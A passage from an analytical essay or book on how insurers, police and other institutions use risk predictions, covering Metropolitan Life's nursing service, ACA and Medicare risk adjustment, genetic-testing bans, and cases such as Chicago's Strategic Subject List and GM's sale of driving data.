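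He reasoned differently about other workers. When he studied metal miners, grinders and polishers, he blamed their lung disease partly on the dust they breathed and called for better safety standards.

Hoffman's argument also reached doctors. *Race and Mortality* (1902), a note in a medical journal, reported his view that charging the races equal insurance rates would be "the height of folly". It suggested that if races differed in their resistance to disease, a patient's nationality would matter for treatment too.

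### Nurses at fifty cents a visit

Metropolitan started its nursing service after a 1905 New York legislative inquiry, the Armstrong investigation, exposed fraud among the large life insurers and showed that industrial insurers charged the poor more than wealthier customers for much smaller benefits. Reformers were also calling for government insurance like Germany's, which would have threatened the industrial insurers' business. Metropolitan's vice-president, Haley Fiske, hired Lee Frankel, who had run a Jewish charity in New York, to organise welfare work for policyholders.

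Lillian Wald, who directed visiting nurses at the Henry Street Settlement in New York, suggested that Metropolitan use them. A trial began in June 1909, and by 1914 the service operated in 1,800 cities and covered an estimated 90% of the company's industrial policyholders.

An agent who found someone ill on his weekly round told Metropolitan, or the family sent in a postcard. The nurse cared for the patient, tidied the sickroom, taught the family how to manage the illness and arranged for a doctor. She also collected data for a report to the company, which paid fifty cents a visit. Policyholders could refuse, and at first some did because they feared the company would subtract the cost from their claims. Others sent for a nurse when they were well, to see whether one would come.

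The agents who had orders not to solicit certain people now reported who was ill. They also delivered health pamphlets on subjects such as tuberculosis, clean milk and infant care, and found that these helped them start conversations and sell policies. According to the National Library of Medicine, Metropolitan distributed more than 500 million pamphlets between 1912 and 1929.

A rough calculation shows how nursing could pay for itself. If a customer who pays ten cents a week for a $100 policy lives a year longer because of the nurse, the company collects another $5.20 in premiums and earns $4 by keeping the $100 invested at an assumed 4% interest. The total of $9.20, before the agent's commission and other costs, covers 18 visits. So the nurses had to add about one year of life for every 18 visits to pay for themselves this way.

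### What the company claimed

Louis Dublin, Metropolitan's statistician, claimed far more than that. In 1920 he estimated that nursing visits had prevented $18 million in death claims. In 1928 he calculated that the average lifespan of an industrial policyholder had risen by 8.4 years, compared with 4.7 years for the general population. He put the company's total gain between 1911 and 1926 at 278,395 lives and $64 million.

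Dublin got these figures by comparing policyholders with the general population, but the two groups differed in more than access to nurses. Policyholders had enough income to pay weekly premiums, and many lived in crowded cities, where cleaner water and milk probably did the most good. The saving also looks too high. It is about $230 per life, so Dublin seems to have counted the whole claim as saved each time a death was postponed, although many of these people would die later with their policies still in force.

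Frankel himself did not believe such claims. In 1917 he told an insurance audience that the companies deserved credit for only a very small part of the fall in mortality, and he credited most of it to public health officials, sanitation and better housing. In 1933 Maurice Taylor, who directed a Jewish welfare association in Boston and supported visiting nursing, pointed out that Metropolitan's death rate in 1928 was 883.6 per 100,000 policyholders, while the rate at Prudential, which had no nurses, was 869.

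Taylor's comparison is weak too. Wolff suggests that Prudential may simply have refused more people. Prudential avoided black customers, who accounted for 13% of Metropolitan's new business in 1915. An insurer that excludes people with high death rates can have healthier policyholders than one that insures and nurses them.

The evidence that the service kept customers is better. More than half of Metropolitan's industrial policies had lapsed at the time of the scandal, but by 1920 the rate was 28%, remarkably low for that kind of insurance. Recovery from the scandal probably explains some of the fall. Still, agents in areas without nurses pressed the company to send them, which suggests that the service helped agents sell policies.

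The strongest evidence that Metropolitan's health work saved lives comes from Framingham, Massachusetts, a town of about 17,000. Between 1917 and 1923 the company and the National Tuberculosis Association, working with state and federal health agencies, tried to find and treat every case of tuberculosis there. Doctors examined about 11,000 people, much as insurance doctors did, but used the results to start treatment. Health spending rose from 40 cents to $2.40 per resident.

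Tuberculosis deaths in Framingham fell from an average of 1.2 per 1,000 residents a year between 1907 and 1916 to 0.4 in 1923, or from about 20 deaths a year to about 7. The rate fell much less in seven comparison towns. Comparing a ten-year average with a single year can exaggerate an improvement, and nobody assigned the towns at random. But Framingham's rate stayed well below that of the other towns for more than twenty years, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The result is evidence for the campaign as a whole, including education and better health services, and does not isolate the effect of the nurses.

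### Why the same companies did both

The simplest explanation is that Metropolitan refused applicants but nursed people who were already customers. The company could turn an applicant away at little cost. Once it had sold a policy, the premium was fixed and the company would have to pay when the customer died, so it could reduce the cost only by delaying the death.

This is mostly right, but companies could also get rid of customers by letting their policies lapse. A 1906 magazine exposé accused some of the larger life insurers of spreading rumours about their own finances so that frightened policyholders would stop paying and lose what they had paid in. Metropolitan's nurses reduced lapses.

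The explanation also doesn't fit Prudential, which insured the same kind of people and had the same reason to delay their deaths but hired no nurses. Hoffman advised against nursing, arguing that industrial insurance was just a contract and that the short-term benefits of nursing were too hard to measure. On his advice, Prudential concentrated on medical statistics, which also won it public respect.

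Timing is another problem, because industrial companies had been paying for their customers' deaths since the 1870s, yet Metropolitan did not send nurses until 1909. Wolff's explanation is that the industry wanted to restore its reputation after the scandal and show that private companies could protect workers better than the state. This also explains why Metropolitan gave pamphlets to people who were not customers and helped to pay for a whole town's health campaign, although it stood to gain a little from less infection around its policyholders. The historian William Rothstein calls the campaign an advertising and public relations programme in *The Metropolitan Life Insurance Company Health Education Programs* (2023), a chapter first printed in 2003.

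Wolff doesn't attribute everything to strategy. Frankel had the agents campaign for public tuberculosis hospitals and tell tenants their rights under a new housing law, work that did little for the company's profits. But the evidence on motives comes largely from company archives, executives' speeches and Hoffman's letters to his employer. The people whom agents never visited left far fewer records.

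Bouk's account better explains the refusals. He argues that companies collected statistics to defend racial discrimination as well as to measure risk. The different treatment of miners, men and black customers supports him, because expected deaths alone would not have produced that pattern.

In 1948 Metropolitan dropped its substandard plans and began to equalise benefits on existing industrial policies, although a 1939 study had found that death rates among black industrial policyholders averaged 83% above those of white ones. Heen attributes the change to the rejection of racial science after the Second World War and to pressure from civil rights groups and a union. Death rates were also falling for everyone, which allowed the company to equalise benefits while cutting its premium rates.

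Metropolitan closed the nursing service in 1953, probably because it no longer paid for itself. Heart disease had replaced infections, which nurses could do the most to treat and prevent, as a leading cause of death. Industrial insurance was also losing customers to group policies bought by employers, so the company had fewer policyholders to nurse.

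## Natural experiments: what happened when insurers lost the right to use a prediction

Before 2014, Americans who bought their own health insurance, rather than getting it through an employer or the government, usually had to disclose their medical history first. In 2010, two Democratic committee chairmen in the House of Representatives asked the four largest for-profit insurers how often they refused these applicants. *Coverage Denials for Pre-Existing Conditions in the Individual Health Insurance Market* (Waxman and Stupak, 2010) reported that Aetna, Humana, UnitedHealth Group and WellPoint had refused more than 651,000 people over three years because of their medical history, about one applicant in seven. Refusals rose 49% between 2007 and 2009, from 172,400 to 257,100 a year, while applications rose 16%.

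The chairmen published this three weeks before an election, in defence of a law they had helped to pass. But the counts came from the insurers' own lawyers and are probably too low. They leave out people whom an insurance agent talked out of applying, and one company supplied figures for a subsidiary with only 32% of its individual business. According to an internal document from one insurer, a third of applicants failed to get cover because of past illness.

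The lists of diagnoses in the insurers' documents are much cruder than Impact Pro's 900 markers. One company had 425 diagnoses that could permanently bar an applicant, including diabetes, angina and pregnancy. Another told its staff in 2006 that they no longer needed to review the file before refusing 14 kinds of applicant, including any woman treated for infertility in the past five years.

Insurers could also accept a person but exclude an existing illness from coverage. The four companies refused to pay 212,800 claims over the same three years because the conditions predated the policies.

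### The Affordable Care Act's three rules

Since January 2014 insurers in the individual market have had to accept every applicant, whatever their health. They may vary the price only by age, location, tobacco use and whether the policy covers one person or a family. They can't charge women more than men, a practice that no earlier federal law had stopped, as Krippner notes in *Gendered Market Devices*.

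Under those two rules alone, an insurer would lose money on every sick customer, so the Act added risk adjustment. The government scores each member based on age, sex and 91 chronic conditions, and insurers with healthier members pay insurers with sicker ones. Suppose two insurers split a market in which the average person costs $5,000 a year, and their members' average scores are 0.8 and 1.2. In simplified terms, the first insurer pays the second $1,000 per member. From 2014 to 2016, a separate reinsurance fund also paid part of very large bills. In 2015 it covered half of a member's claims between $45,000 and $250,000.

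So the Act stopped insurers from using the risk score to set prices and used it instead to adjust the payments they receive. In the payoff model, this was meant to raise P, the insurer's income for a member, to e, the member's expected claims.

### HIV drugs in the costliest tier

An insurer that must accept everyone can still influence who applies. Each plan publishes a formulary, a list of the drugs it covers, sorted into tiers that determine how much the patient pays. In May 2014, months after the new rules began, a formal complaint accused several Florida insurers of putting every HIV drug, including generics, in the most expensive tier. Jacobs and Sommers discussed the complaint in *Using Drugs to Discriminate*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2015.

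They called the practice adverse tiering. Harvard Gazette's *Health insurers may be using drug coverage to discriminate* (2015) says they compared plans in six states that the complaint or similar reports had mentioned with plans in six other states. Of the 48 plans, 12 made patients pay at least 30% of the cost of every drug in a common class of HIV drugs. California Healthline's *Study*, a news summary, gives the average yearly drug cost per patient as $4,892 in those 12 plans and $1,615 in the others. The 12 plans had lower premiums, which would have attracted healthy buyers. Even after accounting for the lower premiums and the legal cap on patients' spending, an HIV patient would have paid about $3,000 more a year in those plans, according to Healio (2015).

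The researchers chose half of the states in the sample because those states were under suspicion, so the one-quarter figure is not a national estimate. The insurers' trade association objected that the study covered only mid-priced "silver" plans. Still, the usual defence of tiers is that they steer patients to a cheaper drug that works as well, and this does not explain why a plan would put the generics in the top tier too, since patients would have no lower-tier drug to switch to.

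Publicity had some effect. International Business Times reported that all the insurers named in the complaint later cut what HIV patients paid, and that one capped patients' costs for each of four drugs at $200 a month.

### Testing every drug class

Jacobs and Sommers showed that some plans treated one illness badly, but they could not show that profit was the reason. Geruso, Layton and Prinz tested this explanation across the whole market in *Screening in Contract Design* (2017; final journal version 2019). They used insurance claims from other health plans to group patients by the class of drug they took, then calculated what an insurer on the new exchanges would have earned from each group after risk adjustment and reinsurance.

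For most groups the payments worked. A patient taking a drug for angina cost about $24,000 a year and brought in about $25,000, so an insurer had no reason to avoid her. But a patient taking a drug such as Copaxone, for multiple sclerosis, cost about $61,000 and brought in $47,000. An insurer that could predict this had a reason to avoid her, because it stood to lose about $14,000 a year.

The economists then compared the 2015 drug lists of 501 exchange plans, covering 10.2 million people, with those of about 3,200 plans that large employers ran and funded themselves, covering 47 million. An employer's own plan doesn't compete for customers, so it gains little by deterring sick people. Exchange plans were stricter in general, so the economists tested whether the gap was wider for drugs that unprofitable patients use.

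For the 5% of drug classes whose users insurers had most reason to avoid, exchange plans were about 30 percentage points more likely to restrict a drug by putting it in a specialty tier, requiring approval in advance or not covering it. Patients often pay a percentage of the price for specialty-tier drugs. For multiple sclerosis drugs, that could mean over $1,000 a month, compared with about $100 in the tier below.

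An innocent explanation is harder to believe because insurers restricted cheap drugs as well as expensive ones when the people who took them were unprofitable for other reasons. The pattern was also strongest for the most popular drugs in a class, which a patient comparing plans would probably look up first. The profits are simulated, though, and drug lists don't show what the people who wrote them intended. Geruso and his colleagues blame the market's rules more than any one insurer, since an insurer with a generous list would attract the patients its rivals were losing money on.

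Some uneven tiering after 2015 looks more like ordinary steering of patients from one drug to another. *Geographic Variation in Qualified Health Plan Coverage and Prior Authorization Requirements* compared two pills that prevent HIV infection and had the same list price in 2020. Exchange plans were more likely to put the older pill in a specialty tier, by 1.8 percentage points in 2018 and 4.1 in 2020. An insurer that wanted to avoid people who take such pills would have restricted both.

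*Computational health economics for identification of unprofitable health care enrollees* used machine learning to pick out unprofitable members from their drug data. An insurer could use such a list to decide which drugs to restrict, or a regulator could use it to decide which payments to raise. By 2016 the government had announced plans to add drug use to the risk-adjustment formula from 2018.

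### Medicare Advantage: healthier than their scores

Risk adjustment had a longer trial in Medicare, the federal programme for people over 65 and some disabled people. Members can stay in traditional Medicare, which pays doctors and hospitals for each service, or join a private Medicare Advantage plan, which gets a fixed sum per member. Plans must accept everyone in their area. Until the early 2000s the sum depended mostly on age, sex and county, and the people who joined these plans were healthier than average. In 2004 Medicare began to base the payment on about 70 disease categories too.

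*How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?*, a 2014 study by Brown, Duggan and colleagues, found that the reform did not reduce overpayment. They explain why with an invented population made up equally of three types of people: healthy people, people with cancer in remission and people having chemotherapy. Attracting a particular type through advertising or benefits costs a plan 1 per healthy person and 2 per cancer patient of either type, because cancer patients are harder to tell apart.

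| | Healthy | Cancer in remission | Chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Payment before the reform | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Plan's profit before | 2 | 0 | −7 |
| Payment after the reform | 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Plan's profit after | −1 | 1.5 | −5.5 |

Before the reform, plans recruit the healthy person, and the government pays 8 for somebody who costs 5. Afterwards, they recruit the patient in remission, and the government pays 9.5 for somebody who costs 6, so the overpayment grows from 3 to 3.5. The formula stops plans from avoiding cancer patients but gives them a reason to look for the ones who cost least. Costs vary much more among sick people than among healthy ones, so plans have more to gain from choosing carefully among the sick.

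To see whether this happened, the economists used a large Medicare survey linked to claims. They could observe a person in two successive years in more than 85,000 cases, including over 1,500 moves from traditional Medicare to a private plan. Before 2004, people who moved had cost $2,847 a year less than people who stayed. After 2004 that gap did not shrink. The risk scores of people who moved did rise, closing about a third of the difference from those who stayed, but they now cost over $1,200 less than their scores predicted. Hispanic patients with a history of heart failure were an extreme case, costing $3,500 less than the payment for them.

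The sample of movers is small and ends in 2006, when the new formula still accounted for only 75% of the score. But records of eight million hospital stays in twelve states support the same conclusion, as do death rates. Members of private plans were 1.4 percentage points less likely to die in a given year than people in traditional Medicare, and this gap was about as large after the reform as before it. The economists used the death rates to estimate that overpayment rose by about $317 per member.

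They also looked for benefits to members that might justify the money, and found little or no improvement in satisfaction or quality of care. There is no sign in these data that plans put more effort into caring for people with particular diagnoses once they could no longer profit from avoiding those people.

It is less certain why the healthier patients joined. Plans may have courted them, or sick people may dislike plans that limit their choice of doctor. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, uses the term favourable selection for the pattern in which people whose scores overstate their costs join private plans more often than people whose scores understate them. In *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), MedPAC estimates that favourable selection costs about 11% of what traditional Medicare would have spent on the same people, or $57 billion in 2026, which is roughly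 $1,600 for each member. The estimate includes everything that makes members cheaper before a plan does anything for them, such as their own reluctance to see a doctor, so only an unknown part of the $57 billion is the result of plans avoiding people.

Paying by diagnosis also rewards a plan for finding more diagnoses. MedPAC attributes another $22 billion to this, even after a revised formula reduced the effect. The total overpayment is $76 billion, or 14%, down from 21% in 2023, mostly because extra diagnoses now add less to payments. Members get part of the money back as extra benefits, but MedPAC estimates that the overpayment also adds about $175 a year to the premium of everyone in Medicare, including people who never joined a private plan.

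The industry disputes these figures. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memorandum from the Better Medicare Alliance, which campaigns for private plans, cites an analysis by Medicare officials that puts the difference in recorded diagnoses at only 1.5% to 2%. That would reduce the $22 billion estimate but not the $57 billion one. Academic estimates also vary. The *Medicare Advantage Research Summary* (2025) from CAHPR, a research centre at Brown University, reports a study that put overpayment from favourable selection at an average of $9.3 billion a year between 2017 and 2020, when fewer people were in private plans. Favourable selection will probably continue as private plans grow, according to Brookings' *Will Medicare Advantage's rise strengthen or weaken favorable selection?*, a 2025 analysis of county data.

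The best evidence that private plans will accept very sick patients if they are paid enough comes from people with kidney failure, a small group who are among the most expensive patients in Medicare. In 2018 private plans roughly broke even on these patients' medical bills, and by 2023 Medicare was paying plans 12% more than those bills. Over the same years Congress let patients already on dialysis join private plans, and enrollment grew rapidly. The legal change explains much of the growth, but plans that expected to lose money on these patients could have made themselves less attractive to them. Some plans may have done so anyway, since about 90% of these patients in private plans faced the highest share of dialysis costs that the law allows.

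A better formula can narrow the gap, but it probably can't close it. The Netherlands has one of the world's most elaborate risk adjustment systems, but *Risk Adjustment in Health Insurance Markets* found that Dutch insurers gained 91 euros a year on the average person without a chronic disease and lost 74 euros on the average person with one. A loss of that size gives insurers far less reason to avoid someone than the $14,000 loss on an American with multiple sclerosis.

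### Medigap, where insurers can still refuse

Federal law gives new Medicare members over 65 six months to buy a Medicare supplement policy, or Medigap, without answering health questions. After that, insurers in most states can usually refuse them. Medigap therefore shows how insurers use predictions when the Affordable Care Act's rules do not apply.

Milliman's brief on choosing conditions by projected profit describes an imaginary insurer that sells 30,000 policies and already refuses people with heart failure, HIV, Parkinson's disease and dozens of other conditions. The model identified rheumatoid arthritis, inflammatory bowel disease and chronic skin ulcers as conditions to add to that list. The projected changes over ten years, in present value, were as follows.

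| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies sold | 30,000 | 28,724 | −1,276 |
| Premiums | $232.4m | $222.5m | −$9.9m |
| Claims | $151.2m | $139.5m | −$11.7m |
| Insurer's gain | $15.0m | $18.9m | +$3.8m |

For each of the 1,276 lost customers, the insurer loses an average of about $7,700 in premiums but avoids about $9,100 in claims. Including other savings, mostly on agents' commissions, it gains about $3,000 per refusal. On the exchanges, refusing the same person would be illegal.

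Milliman's figures show that a modest extra profit can make it worthwhile for an insurer to refuse people with arthritis. They do not establish how many insurers do so, because they are projections and Milliman was advertising a service. The model also does not include any help for these people. A Medigap insurer mostly pays a share of bills that Medicare has already approved, so it has little to gain from providing a nurse.

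Medigap rules also affect private Medicare plans. A woman who joins a private plan at 65 and develops heart failure at 70 can go back to traditional Medicare, but in most states a Medigap insurer can turn her down. Some sick people therefore stay in private plans they would like to leave, which reduces favourable selection.

### Genetic tests

A genetic test can predict an illness decades before the first claim. In the United States, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers from using genetic information, including family history, to refuse people or set their premiums, and bars most employers from using it in hiring and firing. The law does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, and it protects people only until the disease appears. Before 2014, a health insurer could therefore refuse a woman because she had breast cancer, though not because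 she carried a gene that raises the risk of it.

Other countries have gone further. In 2017 Canada made it a crime to require a genetic test, or the result of one, as a condition of any contract, including life insurance. Its Supreme Court upheld the law five to four in 2020. Australian life insurers voluntarily agreed in 2019 not to ask for results on policies below certain amounts, such as A$500,000 of death cover. The Australian government announced in 2024 that it would replace this limit with a ban, and introduced a bill in November 2025. British insurers have agreed with the government to use only one predictive test, for Huntington's disease, and only for life policies above £500,000.

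Insurers fear that people who get a bad result will buy a lot of cover without disclosing the result, and some evidence supports this. Emily Oster and colleagues found in 2010 that Americans who carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which is fatal and leads to years of nursing care, were up to five times as likely as other people to own long-term care insurance. In an earlier trial, people who learned they had a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease were nearly six times as likely to change their long-term care cover as people who were not told.

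A ban's effect on premiums depends on how common the gene is. If one customer in 5,000 carries a gene that adds $100,000 to expected claims, spreading the cost over everyone adds $20 to each policy, or $100 if carriers are five times as likely to buy. An insurer can absorb that. But about a quarter of people carry the Alzheimer's variant, and if many of them took the test and then bought cover, the price could rise enough to drive others away. The case for a ban is therefore much easier to make for Huntington's disease than for common variants in long-term care insurance.

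The counterargument is that people who fear insurers will avoid tests that could save their lives. People do report such fears. In a Canadian survey that Yvonne Bombard and colleagues published in 2009, before the ban, 29% of 233 people at risk of Huntington's disease reported insurance discrimination. Most of those who did blamed their family history rather than a test result, and Canadian law still allows insurers to ask about family history.

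It is harder to show that fear of insurers changes what people do. Only a minority of people at risk of Huntington's disease take the test, even in countries where everyone has health insurance. Oster and others have argued that many would rather keep hoping, since no treatment stops the disease. Fear of insurers ought to matter more for gene variants that raise the risk of breast cancer, because a woman who knows she has one can have more frequent scans or preventive surgery, which may save her life. But testing has become far cheaper and more useful since Canada passed its law, so a rise in testing there would not prove that the law worked.

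Under one compromise, called rational discrimination, insurers could use a genetic result only where good evidence shows that it changes expected claims. The legal scholar Anya Prince has examined this idea at length, and the British agreement comes close to it. The rule would prevent crude mistakes, such as the higher premiums that some American insurers charged healthy carriers of the sickle cell trait in the 1970s.

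The rule would be hard to apply, though, because the evidence keeps changing. Early studies put the risk of breast cancer by age 70 at over 80% for women with a faulty BRCA1 gene, but they covered families chosen because many of the women had cancer. Later work that avoided this bias put the risk at about 65%. An insurer relying on the first figure would have overcharged women for years while complying with the rule. Preventive surgery also removes most of the risk for a woman with the faulty gene, but an insurer that priced only on the gene would still charge her for all of it.

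The compromise also fails to protect the people with the strongest complaint, such as those with the Huntington's mutation, because it requires only that the prediction be accurate. It therefore works better as a minimum standard in markets for large optional policies than as a substitute for a ban on using the prediction for basic amounts of cover.

### Race and life insurance after the bans

State laws against charging black customers more for life insurance are the oldest of these bans and the hardest to evaluate. No American life insurer is known to use race openly now, although doing so remains legal in many states. In *Racial Discrimination in Life Insurance*, Gale, Logue and colleagues (2022) asked whether strong laws still made a difference. They combined a 2014 census survey of working-age adults with a ranking of each state's law in 2012. Seventeen jurisdictions explicitly limited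 or banned the use of race in life insurance rates.

Black adults were 10.8 percentage points less likely than white adults to have life insurance, but about 3.8 points more likely after the researchers allowed for income, wealth, age, marriage and similar differences. This advantage was no bigger in states with strong laws, where both black and white adults were about 3 points less likely to be insured than in other states.

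One explanation is adverse selection. If a law forces insurers to charge everyone the same, the price rises for white customers, who live longer on average, and some of them stop buying insurance. Since most customers are white, total coverage falls. But the same change should also make insurance cheaper for black customers and raise their coverage relative to white people's. The researchers found no sign of that.

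They think a more likely explanation is that states with strong race laws regulate insurance strictly in general, and that strict regulation makes policies scarcer or more expensive. When they added a measure of how strictly each state limited the use of race in other kinds of insurance, such as car and health insurance, the effect of the life insurance law shrank and was no longer statistically significant. The added measure was not significant either, so their explanation remains a reasonable guess.

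The study compares states at one moment instead of following them before and after a change in the law, which makes it weaker than the work on the exchanges or Medicare. With about 40 states in the sample, it could easily miss a modest benefit. It also records only whether people have a policy, not how large it is or what they pay. And if insurers had already stopped using race everywhere, a law against using it would have no effect.

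Insurers could still be using proxies for race. Gale and colleagues note that only a handful of states restrict the use of postcodes or credit scores in life insurance. Researchers at the RAND Corporation can correctly identify a person's race from their surname and the make-up of their neighbourhood more than 90% of the time.

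## Case reports: systems presented as help and used against the people flagged

An insurer that asks health questions before it sells a policy is open about why it asks, but the owners of the next five systems presented them as help. A university promised its new students self-knowledge, a police department promised warnings and services to people at risk of being shot, a sheriff promised schoolchildren mentors, a carmaker promised drivers feedback, and a company that manages care after hospital promised patients a plan for going home. In four of these cases there is good evidence that somebody used the information against the people it described, or planned to, and the fifth case is still in court.

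### Mount St. Mary's: a survey of new students

In 2015, Mount St. Mary's University, a small Catholic school in Emmitsburg, Maryland, asked its new students to fill in a survey. Its introduction, which Nonprofit Quarterly (2016) reprinted, called the survey "a very valuable tool that will help you discover more about yourself".

The president, Simon Newman, wanted to use the answers to remove students. He asked Greg Murry, who directed the first-year course in which students took the survey, for a list of those unlikely to finish the year, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Mount St. Mary president resigns* (2016). Newman wanted 20 to 25 of them gone before the end of September. The date mattered because the university had to count its students on 25 September, and that count would be the starting point for its retention rate, the share of first-year students who return for a second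 year. *Mount President's Attempt to Improve Retention Rate*, a student newspaper story republished by the free speech group FIRE, adds that Newman was already working on the plan before the students arrived.

Getting likely dropouts to leave before the count raises the retention rate even if no one gets help. Suppose 450 students start and 350 return the next year, a retention rate of 77.8%. If 25 of the future dropouts leave before the count, the rate becomes 350 out of 425, or 82.4%. The list doesn't have to be very accurate. If 10 of those 25 would have stayed, the rate still rises to 80%. Any list that does better than picking names at random raises the rate, so the president had little reason to worry about students it wrongly flagged.

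Newman told reporters that the newspaper had misdescribed a plan meant to serve students better, and that some might do well at a less selective college (Higher Ed Dive). The university would have invited the students to leave with a refund, according to Marketplace (2016). This defence is partly convincing, because a student who drops out in May has lost a year's fees, and a refund that students could decline would count as supportive use. But Newman chose the number of students before anyone had answered the survey, and he told a member of staff who objected, "You just have to drown the bunnies." He also chose the deadline to suit the enrolment count, although a student who began to struggle in October needed a refund just as much.

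Professors who opposed the plan said that a university may raise its admission standards but owes support to the students it has already admitted. Metropolitan made the same distinction between applicants and customers, and it gained when its customers lived longer. Mount St. Mary's had the opposite incentive, because a struggling student who left before the count cost the university some fees but improved a published statistic.

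The deadline passed, and none of the reports names a student who left under the plan. The student newspaper published the story on 19 January 2016. Newman then fired two professors, one of them tenured, over their criticism of the programme, and FIRE reported concerns that the university might lose its accreditation. In a *Message from the Chairman of the Board of Trustees*, the board regretted the president's language but objected to the newspaper's account of the programme. Newman resigned on 29 February. The case is well documented because staff leaked his emails, which clearly show what he intended. Because the plan failed, the case can't show how well the survey would have predicted anything.

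### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In 2013 the Chicago police began piloting a list of people at high risk of gun violence, intending to reach them before a shooting. An officer would visit, often with a community worker, to warn the person about the danger and the legal consequences of violence, and to offer help with needs such as work or treatment.

The model estimated a person's chance of being involved in a shooting, without distinguishing likely victims from likely gunmen. A person who needed protection could therefore have the same score as a person whom detectives wanted to arrest. The first version relied heavily on whether people arrested alongside the person had later been killed. The department sent the names to its local commanders.

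*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the pilot, whose list contained 426 people, for the RAND Corporation. The researchers used statistical matching to compare what happened to people on the list with what happened to similar people who were not on it. They also checked whether the city's homicides departed from their earlier trend, and they interviewed police leaders and sat in on management meetings to learn what officers did with the names.

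*Chicago's "Heat List" predicts arrests, doesn't protect people or deter crime* (2016), a post on the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's blog, mathbabe, quotes the finding that people on the list were as likely to be shot or killed as the comparison group. The city's homicides did not change either. But people on the list were nearly three times as likely as the comparison group to be arrested for a shooting. Saunders and colleagues found that commanders had received little guidance on how to use the names, and suggested that some officers had used the list to find suspects in shootings.

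O'Neil had complained before the evaluation that the police arrested many people on the list and then cited the arrests as proof of its accuracy. Arrests can't show that a police prediction was right, because the police make the arrests. The RAND result gives her complaint some support.

The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy rates the evaluation as rigorous in *Individuals*, its database of policing studies, and records no evidence of an effect on crime. However, the department had already listed the people it thought most at risk, so the comparison group had to be at slightly lower risk. That difference alone might explain why people on the list were arrested more often. But if it were the whole explanation, we would expect them to have been shot more often too, and they were not. The police's use of the list is the more likely reason for at least part of the gap in arrests.

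The list was also too short to prevent many homicides. It named 426 people, and three of them were among the 405 people killed in Chicago during roughly the first year. That is a homicide rate of 0.7%, nearly 50 times the city's average, so the model had found people in real danger. But even if the visits had saved all three, homicides would have fallen by less than 1%.

After the evaluation, the department said it had improved the model since the pilot, and it went on to score far more people. A version the city published in 2017 covered nearly 400,000. The department let the programme lapse in November 2019. Chicago's Office of Inspector General reviewed it in January 2020 and criticised its unreliable scores, poorly trained officers and weak controls on who could see the scores inside and outside the department. The office also objected that arrests raised people's scores even when no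 conviction followed.

The Chicago police had promised services to the people flagged on their list, but their officers' daily work was solving crimes, and nothing stopped an officer from using the list for that. The prediction didn't have to be used this way, since another Chicago programme used the risk of being shot to offer men jobs and therapy.

### Pasco County's two lists

Chris Nocco, the sheriff of Pasco County, Florida, ran what he called intelligence-led policing from 2011. The program had two lists, which press reports often merge. One was of "prolific offenders", whom the Sheriff's Office expected to commit more crimes, and the other was of schoolchildren. According to a newspaper investigation reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the Sheriff's Office said that only officers stationed in schools used the children's list, and that they used it to provide support and "mentorship".

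The Sheriff's Office built the children's list by combining school records with child-welfare records. Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff's Office Agrees To End 'Predictive Policing' Program* gives some of the criteria from the programme's documents. One D in a semester, three or four absences in a quarter, or being the victim of a personal crime could mark a child as at risk. Schools commonly use grades and absences to find pupils who may drop out and need tutoring, but the Sheriff's Office treated them as signs of future crime. The list had more than 400 children, far fewer than the number who get a D in a large county, so the office probably required several signs at once.

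The Sheriff's Office did not tell the children or their parents that the children were on a list, which undermines its claim that it was offering support. A family that doesn't know about the list can't decline a mentor or correct a mistake in the record. A child who had been robbed had no way to know that reporting the crime might count against them, much as women in the 1990s did not know that they could lose their insurance by telling a doctor about abuse.

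The evidence of harm comes mostly from the other list. A former deputy said he and his colleagues had orders to "make their lives miserable until they move or sue", according to the Institute for Justice (2021), the law firm that represented the families. Deputies came to people's homes unannounced and wrote tickets for missing house numbers or long grass if the family didn't cooperate. Robert Jones, one of the plaintiffs, told FOX 13 News (*Pasco Sheriff's Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*) that deputies visited his home hundreds of times between May 2015 and May 2016. He said they arrested him six times and his son, a minor, 16 times.

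These accounts come from people who were suing the sheriff, although the deputy's account supports them. Techdirt wrote that pupils on the children's list could expect the same treatment. The evidence for that is much weaker, because the visits the families described in court were part of the offender programme.

The families sued in March 2021, arguing that the programme violated their First, Fourth and Fourteenth Amendment rights, which include freedom of association, protection from unreasonable searches and due process. The judge refused to dismiss the case that August. In 2023 the Sheriff's Office told the court that it was phasing out the offender list, according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2024). The office settled on 4 December 2024, just before the trial. According to the Institute for Justice's announcement, *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), the sheriff admitted that the programme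 had led to repeated constitutional violations and promised never to resume it. His office told Reason that it "will never apologize for keeping our community safe".

101.5 Vibe's *Pasco County Sheriff's Office Settles Predictive Policing Case* reports that a risk fund run by the Florida Sheriffs Association paid the $105,000 settlement. That is less than $9,000 a year over the twelve years from 2011 to 2023. In the payoff model, k, the cost of acting against the people on the list, was therefore small, came late, and was paid by someone else. The promise not to start again probably matters more than the money.

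The lawsuit left the question of the school data unresolved. The US Justice Department reached a separate agreement with the school district over discrimination against pupils with disabilities, including in referrals to the police. The Southern Poverty Law Center's *P.A.S.C.O. Coalition Responds to Settlement Agreement* welcomed the agreement but noted that it did not directly address the sheriff's programme in schools. A Florida appeal court also ruled that the Sheriff's Office broke the state's public records law by withholding documents about the programme, according to Southern Legal Counsel, which brought the case.

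### General Motors' Smart Driver

General Motors offered Smart Driver through OnStar, its connected-car service, as a way for drivers to see and improve how they drove. The car recorded its location and events such as speeding and hard braking.

GM also sold the data to two companies that the driver had never dealt with, the data brokers LexisNexis Risk Solutions and Verisk. They could sell it on to car insurers, which could use it to charge some drivers more. Michigan Public's *General Motors agrees to not sell driver behavior data for five years* (2026) summarises this practice, which The New York Times exposed in March 2024.

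A driver who sees a hard braking event on her phone may ignore it because she remembers that a child ran into the road. An insurer that receives the same event through a broker doesn't have that context, so it counts her as riskier. Insurers would answer that the average matters more than any single event, and that people who often brake hard probably do have more crashes. That would justify using the data to set prices, but not collecting it from people who believed they had signed up for feedback.

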